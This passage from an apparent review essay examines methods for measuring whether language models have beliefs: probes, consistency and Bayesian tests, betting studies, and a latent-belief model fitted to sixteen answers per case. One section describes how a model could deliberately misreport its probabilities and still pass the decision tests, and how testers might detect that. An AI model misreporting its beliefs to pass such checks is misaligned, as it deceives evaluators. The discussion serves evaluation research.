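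The table has no discriminant evidence because none of the four criteria directly requires it. Herrmann and Levinstein know that rival properties can pass one criterion, and they hope that the four together will rule most of them out. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes a rival that could pass all four, which is acceptance. To accept a claim, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent. Acceptance could pass the four criteria because acceptances guide action, occur in every subject, have to be fairly coherent and are often true. But belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, while acceptance shifts with what is at stake. A researcher could therefore hold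 the evidence fixed and raise the stakes. If the probe's reading changes, it may be tracking acceptance. The objection shows that the four criteria need this fifth test, though its results would be hard to interpret if a model's beliefs vary from one context to another, as some philosophers think human beliefs do.

### How much, in what order, and of what truth

Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four criteria as matters of degree and set no threshold. They point out that people aren't perfectly coherent either, only coherent enough for theories of belief to be useful.

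The question of how much consistency is enough for belief goes back at least to *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021), an early attempt to measure such consistency. The models tested had about 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is tiny by present standards. When a model was right about a premise, such as that a viper is a vertebrate, it was also right about what followed, such as that a viper has a brain, in 85.6 per cent of cases. But when a model denied the conclusion, it also denied the premise, as logic requires, in only 16.5 per cent of cases. Hase and colleagues conceded that one might reasonably set a higher standard for belief.

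Later measures haven't set a threshold for belief either. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, asked newer models questions from the same data and counted how often a model that accepted both a premise and the link to its conclusion also accepted the conclusion. A model that answered "yes" to everything would get a perfect score. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models revise their probabilities more closely in line with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a standard for belief should cover such changes over time. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds little exact coherence and proposes measuring how far models depart from the formal theory. This is sensible, but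 it doesn't establish how small the departure must be for a model to count as having beliefs. Comparing a probe's readings with rival scores would be more informative than any fixed threshold. If a score for mere plausibility is as coherent as the probe's readings on the same statements, the coherence of those readings is no reason to call them beliefs.

The criteria can also conflict, and they come without weights. One probe might give coherent readings that have no effect on what the model does, while another finds a state that drives its decisions but violates the laws of probability. This is a realistic worry. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests both whether models' stated beliefs are probabilistically coherent and whether they fit the models' decisions, without expecting the two to agree. Kane's approach helps because it lets the weights depend on the conclusion someone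 wants to draw. Accusing a model of lying requires knowing that it was using the belief it denied, whereas uniformity matters more for monitoring it on unfamiliar subjects. Failures also count against different claims. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model might track truth using different representations for different subjects. It would then still have beliefs in some sense, but one probe couldn't read them all.

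Requiring accuracy raises a more basic difficulty, because a belief can be false. Herrmann and Levinstein limit the requirement to questions where researchers know the answer and are confident that the model should know it too. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where the interpreter starts by assuming that she is right about whether it is raining, but does not assume the same about monetary policy. Once a method reliably finds true beliefs, they expect researchers to extend it to systematically false ones.

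This is a reasonable start, but it doesn't rule out factual accuracy as a rival explanation, because a probe that detects truth regardless of what the model believes would do as well on such questions as a probe for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein mention that models trained on specially made text might have very inaccurate beliefs, and that reasonableness might then be the better criterion. Such models would also supply known groups for validation.

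### Two other accounts of belief

All of this assumes that a belief is something inside the model, but interpretationists disagree. They hold, roughly, that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, adopt this standard from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, trace it to Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson.

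An interpretationist would accept successful predictions of new behaviour as evidence of belief, without needing a probe, provided the predictions come from treating the system as a believer. Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that predictability alone isn't belief. A clock, for example, is perfectly predictable. Smolin and Wilder add the mathematical point that a single number can encode any behaviour if the rule connecting belief to action is flexible enough. The rule therefore has to be simple, for instance that the more strongly a model believes a patient is ill, the more likely it is to order a test. The attribution of belief fails if a researcher needs separate beliefs to explain the model's answer, its bet and its plan.

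The usual doubt about applying this view to models is that they can do too little. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), by Goldstein and Levinstein, raises this as the first challenge, since exchanging text doesn't seem well suited to complex actions. The doubt is weaker now that companies have given models tools and longer tasks, which provide much more behaviour to predict.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, grant that models represent the world and ask what would make a representation a belief. They argue that truth is the standard of correctness for belief. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. The internal states of a model that has only learned to predict text have a different standard, which is whether they help predict the next word,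 and a false picture of the world might do that better than a true one. So on their account such a model generally has no beliefs, however accurate its representations. Further training that rewards truthful answers can change the standard, as can a camera that connects the model's states to the world or training text chosen because it is true.

On this account, the first evidence to ask for is the model's training history. Two models could give identical ratings and probe readings when only one of them might have beliefs, and no score can detect that difference. The history may not show whether a model has beliefs either, because, as Hofweber and his co-authors acknowledge, human raters reward what they believe to be true.

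For models that pass, they propose a measure of credence, or strength of belief. The researcher asks "Is it the case that p?", adds up the probability the model gives to all forms of assent, and divides by the total for assent and dissent:

credence in p = assent / (assent + dissent)

If a model assigns probability 0.60 to assent, 0.15 to dissent and the remaining 0.25 to evasive replies, its credence is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15), or 0.8. This measures only "revealed belief", because the method fails for a model that has learned to lie.

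Coherence has a different role here than in the four criteria. The formula doesn't require the credences in a claim and its denial to add up to 1. A model whose credences don't is less rational, but it may still have beliefs. The philosopher James Joyce argued that a truth-seeking model ought to be coherent, and the numbers from the Dutch book can illustrate his argument. If credences of 0.7 in the claim and 0.6 in its denial are scored by their squared distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, the penalty is 0.45 if the claim is true (0.09 + 0.36) and 0.65 if it is false (0.49 + 0.16). Credences of 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1, are closer to the truth in either case, with penalties of 0.405 and 0.605.

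Yet Hofweber and his co-authors doubt that anyone can correctly interpret an incoherent result from today's models. Training text is full of contradictions, so a model that contradicts itself may be reasoning badly or may have learned its text well. To tell which, researchers would have to train a model from scratch on text whose consistency they control. Readings of 0.8 for both a claim and its denial could therefore mean that the probe is bad, that the model's beliefs are irrational, or that the model accurately learned inconsistent text.

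A validation study therefore has to choose its account of belief before it collects any data. The probe that scored over 80 per cent on its original statements collapsed on negated sentences. Under the four criteria, this counts as a failure to find belief, because accuracy should extend to negated facts and coherence requires opposite readings for a statement and its denial. But no definition can predict how a particular score will behave, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model has a state that meets their criteria. An author who cites them in support of a new belief measure has told readers which results would count against it, but still has to run the tests.

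## Stated probabilities tested against decisions

If a company keeps a model's internal states closed, outsiders can't edit them to test the use standard. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, built a test of use that requires only the model's answers. They ask a model for the probability that a patient has a disease, and they ask it to diagnose the same patient in a separate context window, where it can't see the first conversation. The separation matters because stating a belief can change what people do next, and a model that could see its earlier number might act to match it.

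Yamin and colleagues do not assume that their subject has any particular preferences, unlike economists who pay people for honest forecasts. They imagine an agent that has some belief about whether the patient is ill, assigns a value to each combination of diagnosis and outcome, and usually picks the diagnosis with the highest expected value. They then ask whether any such agent could have made the model's choices if the stated probabilities were its beliefs.

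### Two conditions

Let p be the stated probability of illness, a the action, and θ the outcome (1 if the patient is ill, 0 if healthy). The first condition is

Pr(a | p, θ) = Pr(a | p)

If a model's stated probability p is its belief, its action gives no further information about the outcome to anyone who already knows p. For example, among patients to whom the model gives a 30 per cent chance of illness, it must diagnose illness equally often in the healthy and the ill. The model can't see the outcome, so everything it knows about the outcome is in its belief, and nothing else can make its diagnoses more accurate. Risk aversion can't explain a failure of this test, because it changes how the model acts on its belief, not what it believes.

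Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.30 probability of being ill, and 30 of them are ill. In the separate conversations, it diagnoses illness in 18 of the 30 ill patients (60 per cent) and 14 of the 70 healthy ones (20 per cent). The first condition requires these rates to be equal. A nurse who knew only the stated probability would put every patient's risk at 30 per cent. If she also saw the diagnoses, she could raise her estimate to 56 per cent for the patients diagnosed as ill (18 of 32) and lower it to 18 per cent for the rest (12 of 68). Something in the records affected the model's diagnoses but not its stated probabilities, so 0.30 can't have been the belief it based the diagnoses on.

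The second condition is that choices shift in one direction as p rises. With two possible diagnoses, this means that the share of patients diagnosed as ill rises steadily with p. Yamin and colleagues also let the model defer, and with three actions the right order is less obvious. They therefore give each action a weight dₐ, which is how much better the action turns out when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. If qₐ(p) is the share of cases at probability p in which the model takes action a, the average weight of its choices is

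m(p) = Σₐ qₐ(p) dₐ

There must be some set of weights, not all equal, for which m(p) never falls as p rises.

If an agent makes one mix of choices at p = 0.2 and another at p = 0.6, then the first mix must suit it at least as well as the second at 0.2, and the second at least as well as the first at 0.6. When we add these two inequalities, the terms that don't depend on the probability cancel, which leaves (0.6 − 0.2) × (m(0.6) − m(0.2)) ≥ 0. So m(0.6) is at least as large as m(0.2).

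Yamin and colleagues prove that both conditions hold if and only if some near-rational agent that truly believes the stated probabilities would produce exactly the observed pattern of probabilities, outcomes and actions. A tester who sees only this pattern and assumes nothing about what the model values therefore has no further test to run.

The first condition isn't enough alone. Yamin and colleagues describe an agent that acts at random and states a random number between 0 and 1 as its probability. This agent meets the condition because its actions carry no information about the outcome. The second condition excludes it only in a strict form that requires choices to shift with p. Without that requirement the agent passes, because its choices are the same at every p, so m(p) stays flat and never falls. A model that can't tell ill patients from healthy ones also meets the first condition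 easily, because it has no information to leave out of its stated probability.

A model that diagnosed illness less often as its stated risk rose would also meet the second condition, because the free weights allow its choices to fit an agent with perverse preferences.

### Results on medical cases

Yamin and colleagues tested language models on four tasks. One was to diagnose structural heart disease from demographic details and heart findings, and another was to diagnose diabetes from answers to a health survey. The other two concerned fever and colic in children and drew on probability models built by a paediatric expert. The language models were GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout. They tested each one on 200 cases per task, with five repetitions.

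All 16 pairs of model and task failed the first condition. The test estimated conditional mutual information, which measures how much the action reveals about the outcome beyond what p reveals, and which should be zero if the condition holds. To see how much the failures mattered, Yamin and colleagues trained one statistical predictor to guess the outcome from p alone and another to guess it from p and the action, then compared their squared errors on unseen cases.

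| Model setting | Average cut in error from adding the action | Tasks with strictly monotone choices | Shift in p under a reworded prompt | Ordinary variation in p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6% | 2 of 4 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 5% | 2 of 4 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5% | 3 of 4 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% | 2 of 4 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

For the invented patients, adding the diagnoses cuts the squared error from 0.21 to about 0.18, or by 15 per cent, which is Llama's average reduction. The cut would be about 5 per cent if the model had diagnosed illness in 12 of the ill patients and 13 of the healthy ones. Even then, the nurse could use the diagnoses to separate patients with a 48 per cent risk from patients with a 24 per cent risk. Yamin and colleagues call the failures of the strongest models small, and they are small as a share of total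 error, but a diagnosis can still add a good deal of information about a single patient.

The finding that every pair failed calls for some caution. Adding the action clearly reduced prediction error in only eight of the 16 pairs, including all four for heart disease, and it made predictions slightly worse for DeepSeek on colic. The information test would overstate the dependence if it treated five answers about one patient as five patients, because those answers share an outcome and tend to share a diagnosis. The comparison of errors avoids this problem by keeping all the answers about a patient in the same set, either training or test.

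Noise could also produce a failure. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same question about the same patient, p varied with a standard deviation of about 0.10. If each p is a noisy reading of a steadier belief, the diagnosis adds information because it is a second reading of the same belief. The model would then be acting on its belief, and the stated number would be an imperfect measure of it. Averaging the five probabilities for each patient before applying the test would show how much of the failure is noise. Smolin and Wilder go further and infer a single belief from many answers.

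Poor calibration doesn't seem to explain the failures. When a calibrated model gives patients a 0.30 probability of being ill, 30 per cent of them are ill. Yamin and colleagues rescaled the stated probabilities to match the actual frequencies. The dependence remained in all 16 pairs and increased in 15. Part of the increase may be an artefact, because this kind of rescaling can merge neighbouring values and lose information.

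The models did better on the second condition. Yamin and colleagues sorted the cases into five groups by stated probability, searched for the most favourable weights, and recorded the smallest step in m(p) from one group to the next. For example, if a model chose between two diagnoses and diagnosed illness in 10, 30, 35, 70 and 90 per cent of the cases in the five successive groups, the smallest step would be 0.05. The smallest step was clearly above zero for nine of the 16 pairs and compatible with zero for six, including all four for diabetes. The remaining pair, Llama on fever, violated the condition. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning came closest to passing the first condition on diabetes, where its smallest step was zero. A model that gave nearly every patient the same diagnosis would produce both results, so this near-pass is weak evidence that the model acted on its stated probability.

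The last two columns of the table help show whether the models were obeying the prompt. In a second version of the question, Yamin and colleagues told the models that their answers would be scored by squared error, which rewards honest reporting. A belief about a patient's heart shouldn't depend on the scoring rule. In three of the four settings, the shift was no larger than ordinary variation, but Llama's probabilities moved more than twice as far, which suggests that the request itself partly determined Llama's answers.

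### Coherent numbers and consistent choices

Yamin and colleagues separately tested whether the stated probabilities are coherent, using the law of iterated expectation. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk at 0.30, the chance of an abnormal electrocardiogram at 0.5, and the risk at 0.60 if the electrocardiogram is abnormal and 0.20 if it is normal. The last three answers imply a risk of 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.40, so the stated 0.30 is incoherent with them. The models' errors were typically much larger than those of a statistical predictor trained on the true probabilities, and no model was consistently best. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. Yamin and colleagues had expected this, because an agent can sincerely hold and act on incoherent beliefs.

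How coherent a model looks also depends on how researchers question it. Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that earlier models often broke the rules of probability in the same systematic ways as people. Newer models that reason before answering mostly obey the basic rules within a single conversation, according to *From Prompts to Posteriors*. When the same study made models state probabilities without reasoning first, the models updated badly on a series of experiments. On average, they ended up giving the true hypothesis a probability over 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian reasoner did.

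Betting compares stated probabilities with choices more directly. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for probabilities on 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed them market odds and asked them to bet. A model that gives 0.35 to an event priced at 0.25 should bet on the event. No model bet in the direction its stated probabilities implied more than 79 per cent of the time in any setting, and the GPT models bet against theirs most of the time.

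Inability to bet doesn't explain this for the stronger models. Pal and colleagues had the models bet on a fair coin at skewed odds, and all but one consistently took the right side. The models also mostly chose the same side of a question under two different instructions about what to maximize, so something fairly stable was driving the bets. They might have had a habit of backing the likelier outcome whatever the price, in which case a model that gave 0.35 to an event would bet against it at any odds. The design may also exaggerate the conflict. The models saw the market price only when they had to bet, and a price based on many forecasters is evidence. A model that came to agree with the price would have no reason to prefer either side, but the prompt still required it to bet.

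In another test of action, Pal and colleagues challenged a model's answers and recorded whether it abandoned them. If confidence guides behaviour, the model should defend its surest answers most often. On a scale where 1 means it always does, GPT-4o averaged 0.84. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.59 when the researchers measured confidence by sampling 100 answers and counting how many agreed, but only 0.04 when they used the probability that the model gave to calling its answer true. The model behaved the same way in both analyses, so the difference must come from the belief measure.

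The same study also tested updating. Pal and colleagues gave models a random selection of a patient's measurements, asked whether the patient would count as diabetic, revealed the rest and asked again. They compared the second probability with what Bayes' rule requires, given the model's own estimates of how likely the new measurements were in diabetic and in healthy patients:

updated p = L₁p / (L₁p + L₀(1 − p))

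Here p is the first probability, and L₁ and L₀ are the estimates for diabetic and healthy patients. With p = 0.30, L₁ = 0.6 and L₀ = 0.2, the rule gives 0.56. A model that then stated 0.80 would be off by 24 points, which was the typical gap for the most consistent model. The gap for the least consistent model was about 50 points. For every model except GPT-4o, the second probability predicted the diagnosis less well than the first. Some of this may be an artefact of the measure. Pal and colleagues used the probability that the model would answer "T" rather than "F", and a model that always gives the more likely answer will put nearly all its weight on "T" even if it puts the chance of diabetes at only 70 per cent.

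Across the seven models, agreement with Bayes' rule correlated at 0.96 with both accuracy and calibration on the diabetes task. Agreement between bets and stated probabilities correlated with calibration at between −0.46 and 0.25, depending on the setting. With only seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so the betting figures show no reliable relationship. The near-perfect correlation between Bayesian consistency and accuracy makes it harder to use that consistency as evidence of belief, because accuracy is one of the rival constructs.

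Bayesian consistency also doesn't guarantee good decisions. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared how far several ways for a model to take in evidence depart from Bayes' rule. Some were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb and often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong. Suppose a model starts with a 0.30 probability that a patient is ill, then learns that the patient has a certain symptom. It treats the symptom as four times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones, when it is really twice as common. Exact calculation takes the model to 0.63, but the right answer is 0.46. If it moved only halfway, it would reach 0.47. It would then be more accurate but less coherent, and we still wouldn't know which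 number its decisions follow.

Samanta and colleagues (2026) report in *BayesBench* that scaling from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters improved how models accumulated evidence about a hidden state, but didn't reliably improve predictions that depended on that state. In strategic games, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that beliefs read from the models' activations were consistently more accurate than the beliefs the models stated. If the same holds for medical cases, it would help explain why diagnoses contain information that the stated probabilities lack. But the models in the games often failed to turn either kind of belief into the best move.

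### What a pass would leave open

Yamin and colleagues state that passing both conditions is closer to a failure to refute the stated probabilities than to proof that the model believes them. They add that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport and still pass.

A model could meet both conditions while misreporting its beliefs in a simple way. Suppose it always states half the probability it believes, and diagnoses illness whenever its real belief is above 0.5. It would then diagnose illness exactly when its stated probability was above 0.25, so the diagnosis would add no information about the outcome beyond the stated probability. The model would also diagnose illness more often as the stated probability rose. To an observer, it would look like an honest doctor who diagnoses illness above a 25 per cent risk because he considers a missed case three times as bad as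 a false alarm.

A tester could try to tell the honest agent from the misreporting one by stating in the prompt how much weight each type of error carries. If a missed case and a false alarm count equally, an honest agent that uses those weights should start diagnosing illness at a stated probability of 0.5, while the misreporting agent would still start at 0.25. This test works only if the model uses the weights it is given, and *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a follow-up by Yamin and other researchers in which models tended to fall back on their own preferences instead of the user's. A threshold of 0.25 could therefore still come from an honest model that gives missed cases more weight than the prompt specified.

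## One belief inferred from sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder also tell models how heavily to weigh each type of error, but they ask sixteen questions about every case and don't treat any single answer as the belief. Their method gives each case a hidden number z between 0 and 1 that represents how strongly the model believes a claim, such as that a patient has chronic kidney disease. If the model acts as though it has such a belief, an observer who infers z from some of its answers should be able to predict the others.

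| Question about the patient | Versions |
|---|---|
| How probable is kidney disease, as a number from 0 to 1? | 1 |
| How likely is it, on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely"? | 1 |
| Which of five ranges contains the probability? | 1 |
| Should the patient be screened? (no further guidance) | 1 |
| Should the patient be screened, if the rule is to screen at a probability of at least 5, 10, 20 or 33.3 per cent? | 4 |
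| Would you accept a bet that wins 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point otherwise? | 4 |
| Should the patient be screened, if missing an ill patient costs 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as much as screening a healthy one? | 4 |

The rules, bets and costs have matching thresholds. A bet that wins 4 points or loses 1 breaks even at a probability of 20 per cent (0.20 × 4 = 0.80 × 1), and so does screening when a missed case costs four times as much as a needless screening. An agent that cares only about the expected result should treat both like a rule to screen at 20 per cent.

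### From a hidden number to an answer

A Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, connects z to the stated probability:

stated probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

The reports average z, and φ controls how tightly they cluster around it. If z is 0.30 and φ is 20, the reports have a standard deviation of 0.10, about the variation Yamin and colleagues found when they repeated a question.

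Each yes-or-no decision has a logistic curve:

logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β logit(z), with β > 0

Here logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). The decision threshold is the value of z at which logit(z) = −α/β and the chance of a "yes" is one half. β controls how sharply the choice changes there. With a threshold of 0.20 and a β of 3, the model would recommend screening 8 per cent of the time for a patient with z = 0.10 and 83 per cent of the time for one with z = 0.30. The two five-option questions use a similar curve with several cut-offs.

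An observer infers z by using the curves to work back from the answers. Suppose z could only be 0.10 or 0.30, and both were initially equally likely. One recommendation to screen would raise the probability that z is 0.30 from 50 to 91 per cent. It would also raise the predicted probability of a "yes" to another question with the same curve from 46 to 77 per cent. The full calculation covers the whole range of z. It assumes that the answers are independent once z is fixed, so z has to account for everything they have in common.

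The curves have to be simple because the thirteen decisions have 8,192 possible patterns of "yes" and "no". If the curves could rise and fall freely, each pattern could have its own value of z, and one number would reproduce all thirteen decisions even for a model that tossed a coin each time. Hiding some answers would reveal the coin tosses, but not a consistent oddity, such as accepting bets only on patients of middling risk. The measure therefore uses curves that can only rise, which is the monotonicity condition from the previous section. Each decision then switches from "no" to "yes" once as z increases. Thirteen sharp thresholds allow at most 14 patterns, and the measure has to treat any other pattern as noise.

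### How well one number predicts the rest

Smolin and Wilder tested nine language models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. The patients in the first domain came from a US national health survey. In the second, the models read transcripts of Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, they read the materials of a social-science experiment and forecast which of two conditions would produce the higher average response. For each model and domain, the researchers estimated the curves on four fifths of the cases and tested them on the rest. In the test cases, they inferred z from the three probability reports to predict the thirteen decisions, then inferred z from the decisions to predict the reports.

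The main measure was the concordance index. It uses pairs of cases, such as two patients, where the model accepted a bet for one and declined it for the other. The index is the share of these pairs that the prediction puts in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5. Capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95 in all three domains, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variance in their answers. Weaker models did much worse. A constant tendency to say "yes" can't produce these scores, because the index only compares cases on the same question.

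The weak models' scores are less secure, because Smolin and Wilder kept a case only if a program could read all sixteen answers. They kept over 95 per cent of cases for most models, but for Llama 3.1 70B they kept only 63 per cent in Werewolf and 80 per cent in forecasting. If failures were independent, errors in fewer than 3 per cent of answers would be enough to remove 37 per cent of cases. But if long or confusing transcripts caused the failures, Llama's score describes only the easier games. The supplement reports the retention rates but no second analysis that includes the dropped cases, although the method could skip a missing answer and infer z from the others. This problem hardly affects the main finding about capable models.

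In the best of those models, the answer to a single question, the stated probability, recovered over 90 per cent of z's above-chance predictive performance. For example, if all the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.90, where chance is 0.50, a stated probability that gave 0.87 would recover 0.37/0.40, or about 93 per cent. In weak models the stated probability was a much poorer summary. This supports simply asking a capable model for its probability, at least when the aim is to predict its other answers about the same case.

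The failures that Yamin and colleagues found also look smaller when z replaces a single report. Smolin and Wilder measured how closely decisions still varied with the true outcome among cases with the same z, relative to how common the outcome was. The average was below 5 per cent for highly capable models. It would be 28 per cent for the invented patients in the previous section. The check is lenient, though, because the decision being tested was one of the sixteen answers used to infer z.

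### New framings, new domains and instructed thresholds

So far, the observer had already seen the same kinds of decision in other cases. For a harder test, Smolin and Wilder used one curve for all the rules, bets and costs, which depends on the instructed threshold τ:

logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

They estimated α and β from two of the three framings, or two of the three domains, and predicted the third. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked "yes" and "no" answers almost perfectly and accounted for about 60 to 80 per cent of the variance. Predictions for the less capable models lost much more accuracy.

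Part of this success was easy to achieve because, when the observer infers z from decisions, the evidence includes questions that any consistent agent would answer the same way as the target, such as the rule to screen at 20 per cent and the bet that wins 4 points. Inferring z from the probability reports avoids this overlap and gave similar results, except that predictions for Werewolf from the other domains explained less of the variance.

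The estimated thresholds can also help detect the misreporting model of the previous section, which states half the probability it believes. Because z takes its scale from the stated probability, such a model would seem to act at 10 per cent when told to act at 20. Smolin and Wilder show the thresholds of three models, and GPT-5.6 Terra's were closest to the instructed ones. This is evidence that Terra doesn't misreport in that simple way, though it could still be adjusting its decisions to match its reports.

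Weaker models showed strong framing effects. Many of them needed a higher z to accept a bet than to follow the equivalent rule, which could also reflect aversion to risk. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models still have degrees of belief, though not necessarily as probabilities. They may be right, but the main analysis uses a separate α and β for each question, so it doesn't penalize distortions that leave the cases in the same order. A model could do well in that analysis while badly misunderstanding odds. The shared curve penalizes more of these distortions, and the weaker models' losses on it suggest that their numbers support predictions only about familiar kinds of question.

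### What more flexible versions add

Smolin and Wilder checked whether their simple formula had missed something. One alternative replaced each logistic curve with a flexible line that could bend at seven points but still had to rise. Another gave each case two hidden numbers, so that a decision could depend on a second disposition as well as the belief:

logit Pr(yes | z₁, z₂) = α + β₁ logit(z₁) + β₂ logit(z₂)

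The second number might measure a readiness to recommend screening for some patients regardless of how likely they are to be ill. The researchers hid one answer at a time and predicted it from the other fifteen, in all 27 combinations of model and domain. Neither alternative noticeably improved the predictions.

This is good evidence that the sixteen answers have one main thing in common and that the logistic curves describe it well enough. It doesn't show that this thing is belief, because one number would also be enough if every answer reflected how ill the patient sounds. The test also can't detect an influence on only one question, because the other fifteen answers contain no information about it. More importantly, every question concerns the same event, so a second number would have little to explain. If the list had included "How many doctors would expect this patient to be ill?" or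 "How typical is this profile?", a second number might have been needed, and researchers could then have checked which one the decisions follow.

### How different the sixteen questions are

These results are convergent and predictive evidence, but every answer is a text reply to a prompt containing the same case and an instruction to reason first. Four of the thirteen decisions state a probability threshold, so the obvious way to answer is to estimate the probability while reasoning and compare it with the threshold, which makes the decision close to a second probability report. The bets and cost rules encourage the same calculation.

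Agreement among these answers could therefore come largely from shared method variance. A model that makes steady estimates and follows instructions would score well, which may be why scores rise with general capability. The strongest convergent evidence would come from the plain decision, whose prompt mentions no probability or payoff. Reporting its concordance separately would show how much the result depends on the prompts that ask for a calculation.

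Some simpler response habits, such as a preference for the first option, are less of a threat. Option A goes with a high probability in all thirteen decisions, but it means "very unlikely" on the five-step scale. If a model chose the first option more often in some cases than in others, its decisions in those cases would all point to a higher probability while its answers on that scale pointed to a lower one, which would weaken the fit.

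### A predictor that sees only the case

The largest gap is in discriminant evidence. A kidney patient's profile has only twelve entries, including age, diabetes, high blood pressure and body mass index. A formula could predict each of the model's answers directly from these entries, without assuming a hidden belief. Neither the main text nor the supplement reports how well such a formula would do.

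Psychologists have long described human judges in this way. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies their lens model, which treats a judgment as a weighted sum of visible cues, to organizations and language models. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) fitted such a formula to models' choices between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The formula, a logistic regression on the differences between the ratings, matched 80.4 per cent of choices on new problems. The attribute a model named as most important matched the one the regression identified in only 61 per cent of cases.

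Freedman and Toni take the regularity of the choices as evidence for a weak, "superficial" kind of belief. But their formula contains only weights on attributes, with no estimate of whether any statement is true. If a similar formula were as successful in Smolin and Wilder's study, it would offer an alternative explanation to the belief they infer. The two percentages can't be compared directly, since matching choices and ranking pairs are different tasks, but it would be surprising if a patient's age and diabetes did not help predict a model's decision to screen.

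Smolin and Wilder argue that z has a use that a typical trained predictor lacks, because it transfers to unseen framings and domains. This argument is reasonable, since a formula for age and diabetes can't be applied to werewolves. But the observer still sees some of the model's answers in the new domain, and any quantity that orders the cases and combines with the instructed threshold could transfer in the same way.

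A tie between z and the twelve entries wouldn't show that the model has no belief, because a belief about a patient should depend on the patient's profile. The better test is whether z adds information beyond the twelve entries. Suppose the model's stated probability for one patient is ten points higher than the profile formula predicts. If the model also accepts more bets on that patient than the formula predicts, its answers share something beyond a common response to the profile.

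Researchers can also test accuracy as a rival explanation with existing data, because all nine models answered questions about the same cases. They could try to predict Terra's decisions from the probabilities stated by another strong model, GPT-5.6 Luna, especially where the two models disagree. If Luna's probabilities predicted those decisions as well as Terra's own, z would be a good estimate of the risk but a poor measure of what Terra in particular believes.

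### Whether the belief belongs to the model or to one conversation

One of Smolin and Wilder's experiments held the case fixed. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about 30 cases per domain without asking for a number, and sampled five passages of reasoning for each case. They then continued each passage five times with a request for a probability. About half of the variance among the 25 answers to a case came from differences between the passages. For instance, if the answers to one case had a standard deviation of 0.10, differences between passages and variation after a given passage would each have a standard deviation of about 0.07. This variance doesn't include differences between cases, which is why answers from separate conversations can still rank patients well.

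For each case, they next asked all sixteen questions after each of 20 passages. Answers that came after the same passage generally predicted one another better than answers that came after different passages about the same case, sometimes much better. A formula based only on the patient's profile would make the same prediction after every passage, so it can't explain the difference. But a passage may say that kidney disease is "fairly unlikely", and the answers after it could agree because they all rely on that sentence. One control would be to present the passage as another person's opinion. If the passage still moved the answers just as much, the model would be following the text regardless of who wrote it, and the agreement would be weaker evidence of a belief formed by reasoning.

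The experiment bears on the question of what has the belief, which a single score for "the model" hides. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers attributes "quasi-beliefs" to a thread, an entity tied to the memory of one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that he rejects the model itself as the holder of these states, partly because it behaves so differently from one context to the next. They favour the model as it runs in one conversation, but also take seriously the view that beliefs belong to a persona, a character that the model can adopt in many conversations.

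On the thread view, z is hard to place, because the main study asks each question in a fresh prompt and the sixteen answers therefore come from sixteen different threads. z describes what those threads tend to conclude. Its success shows that new conversations with a capable model reach similar conclusions about the same case. This is some evidence that the model itself has a belief, and against the claim that models are too inconsistent to have any. The belief could equally belong to the default persona, because the prompts never assign another. Wilder raises the possibility that a model is a platform for several agents with different beliefs. Repeating the sixteen questions under several personas would show whether z stays the same.

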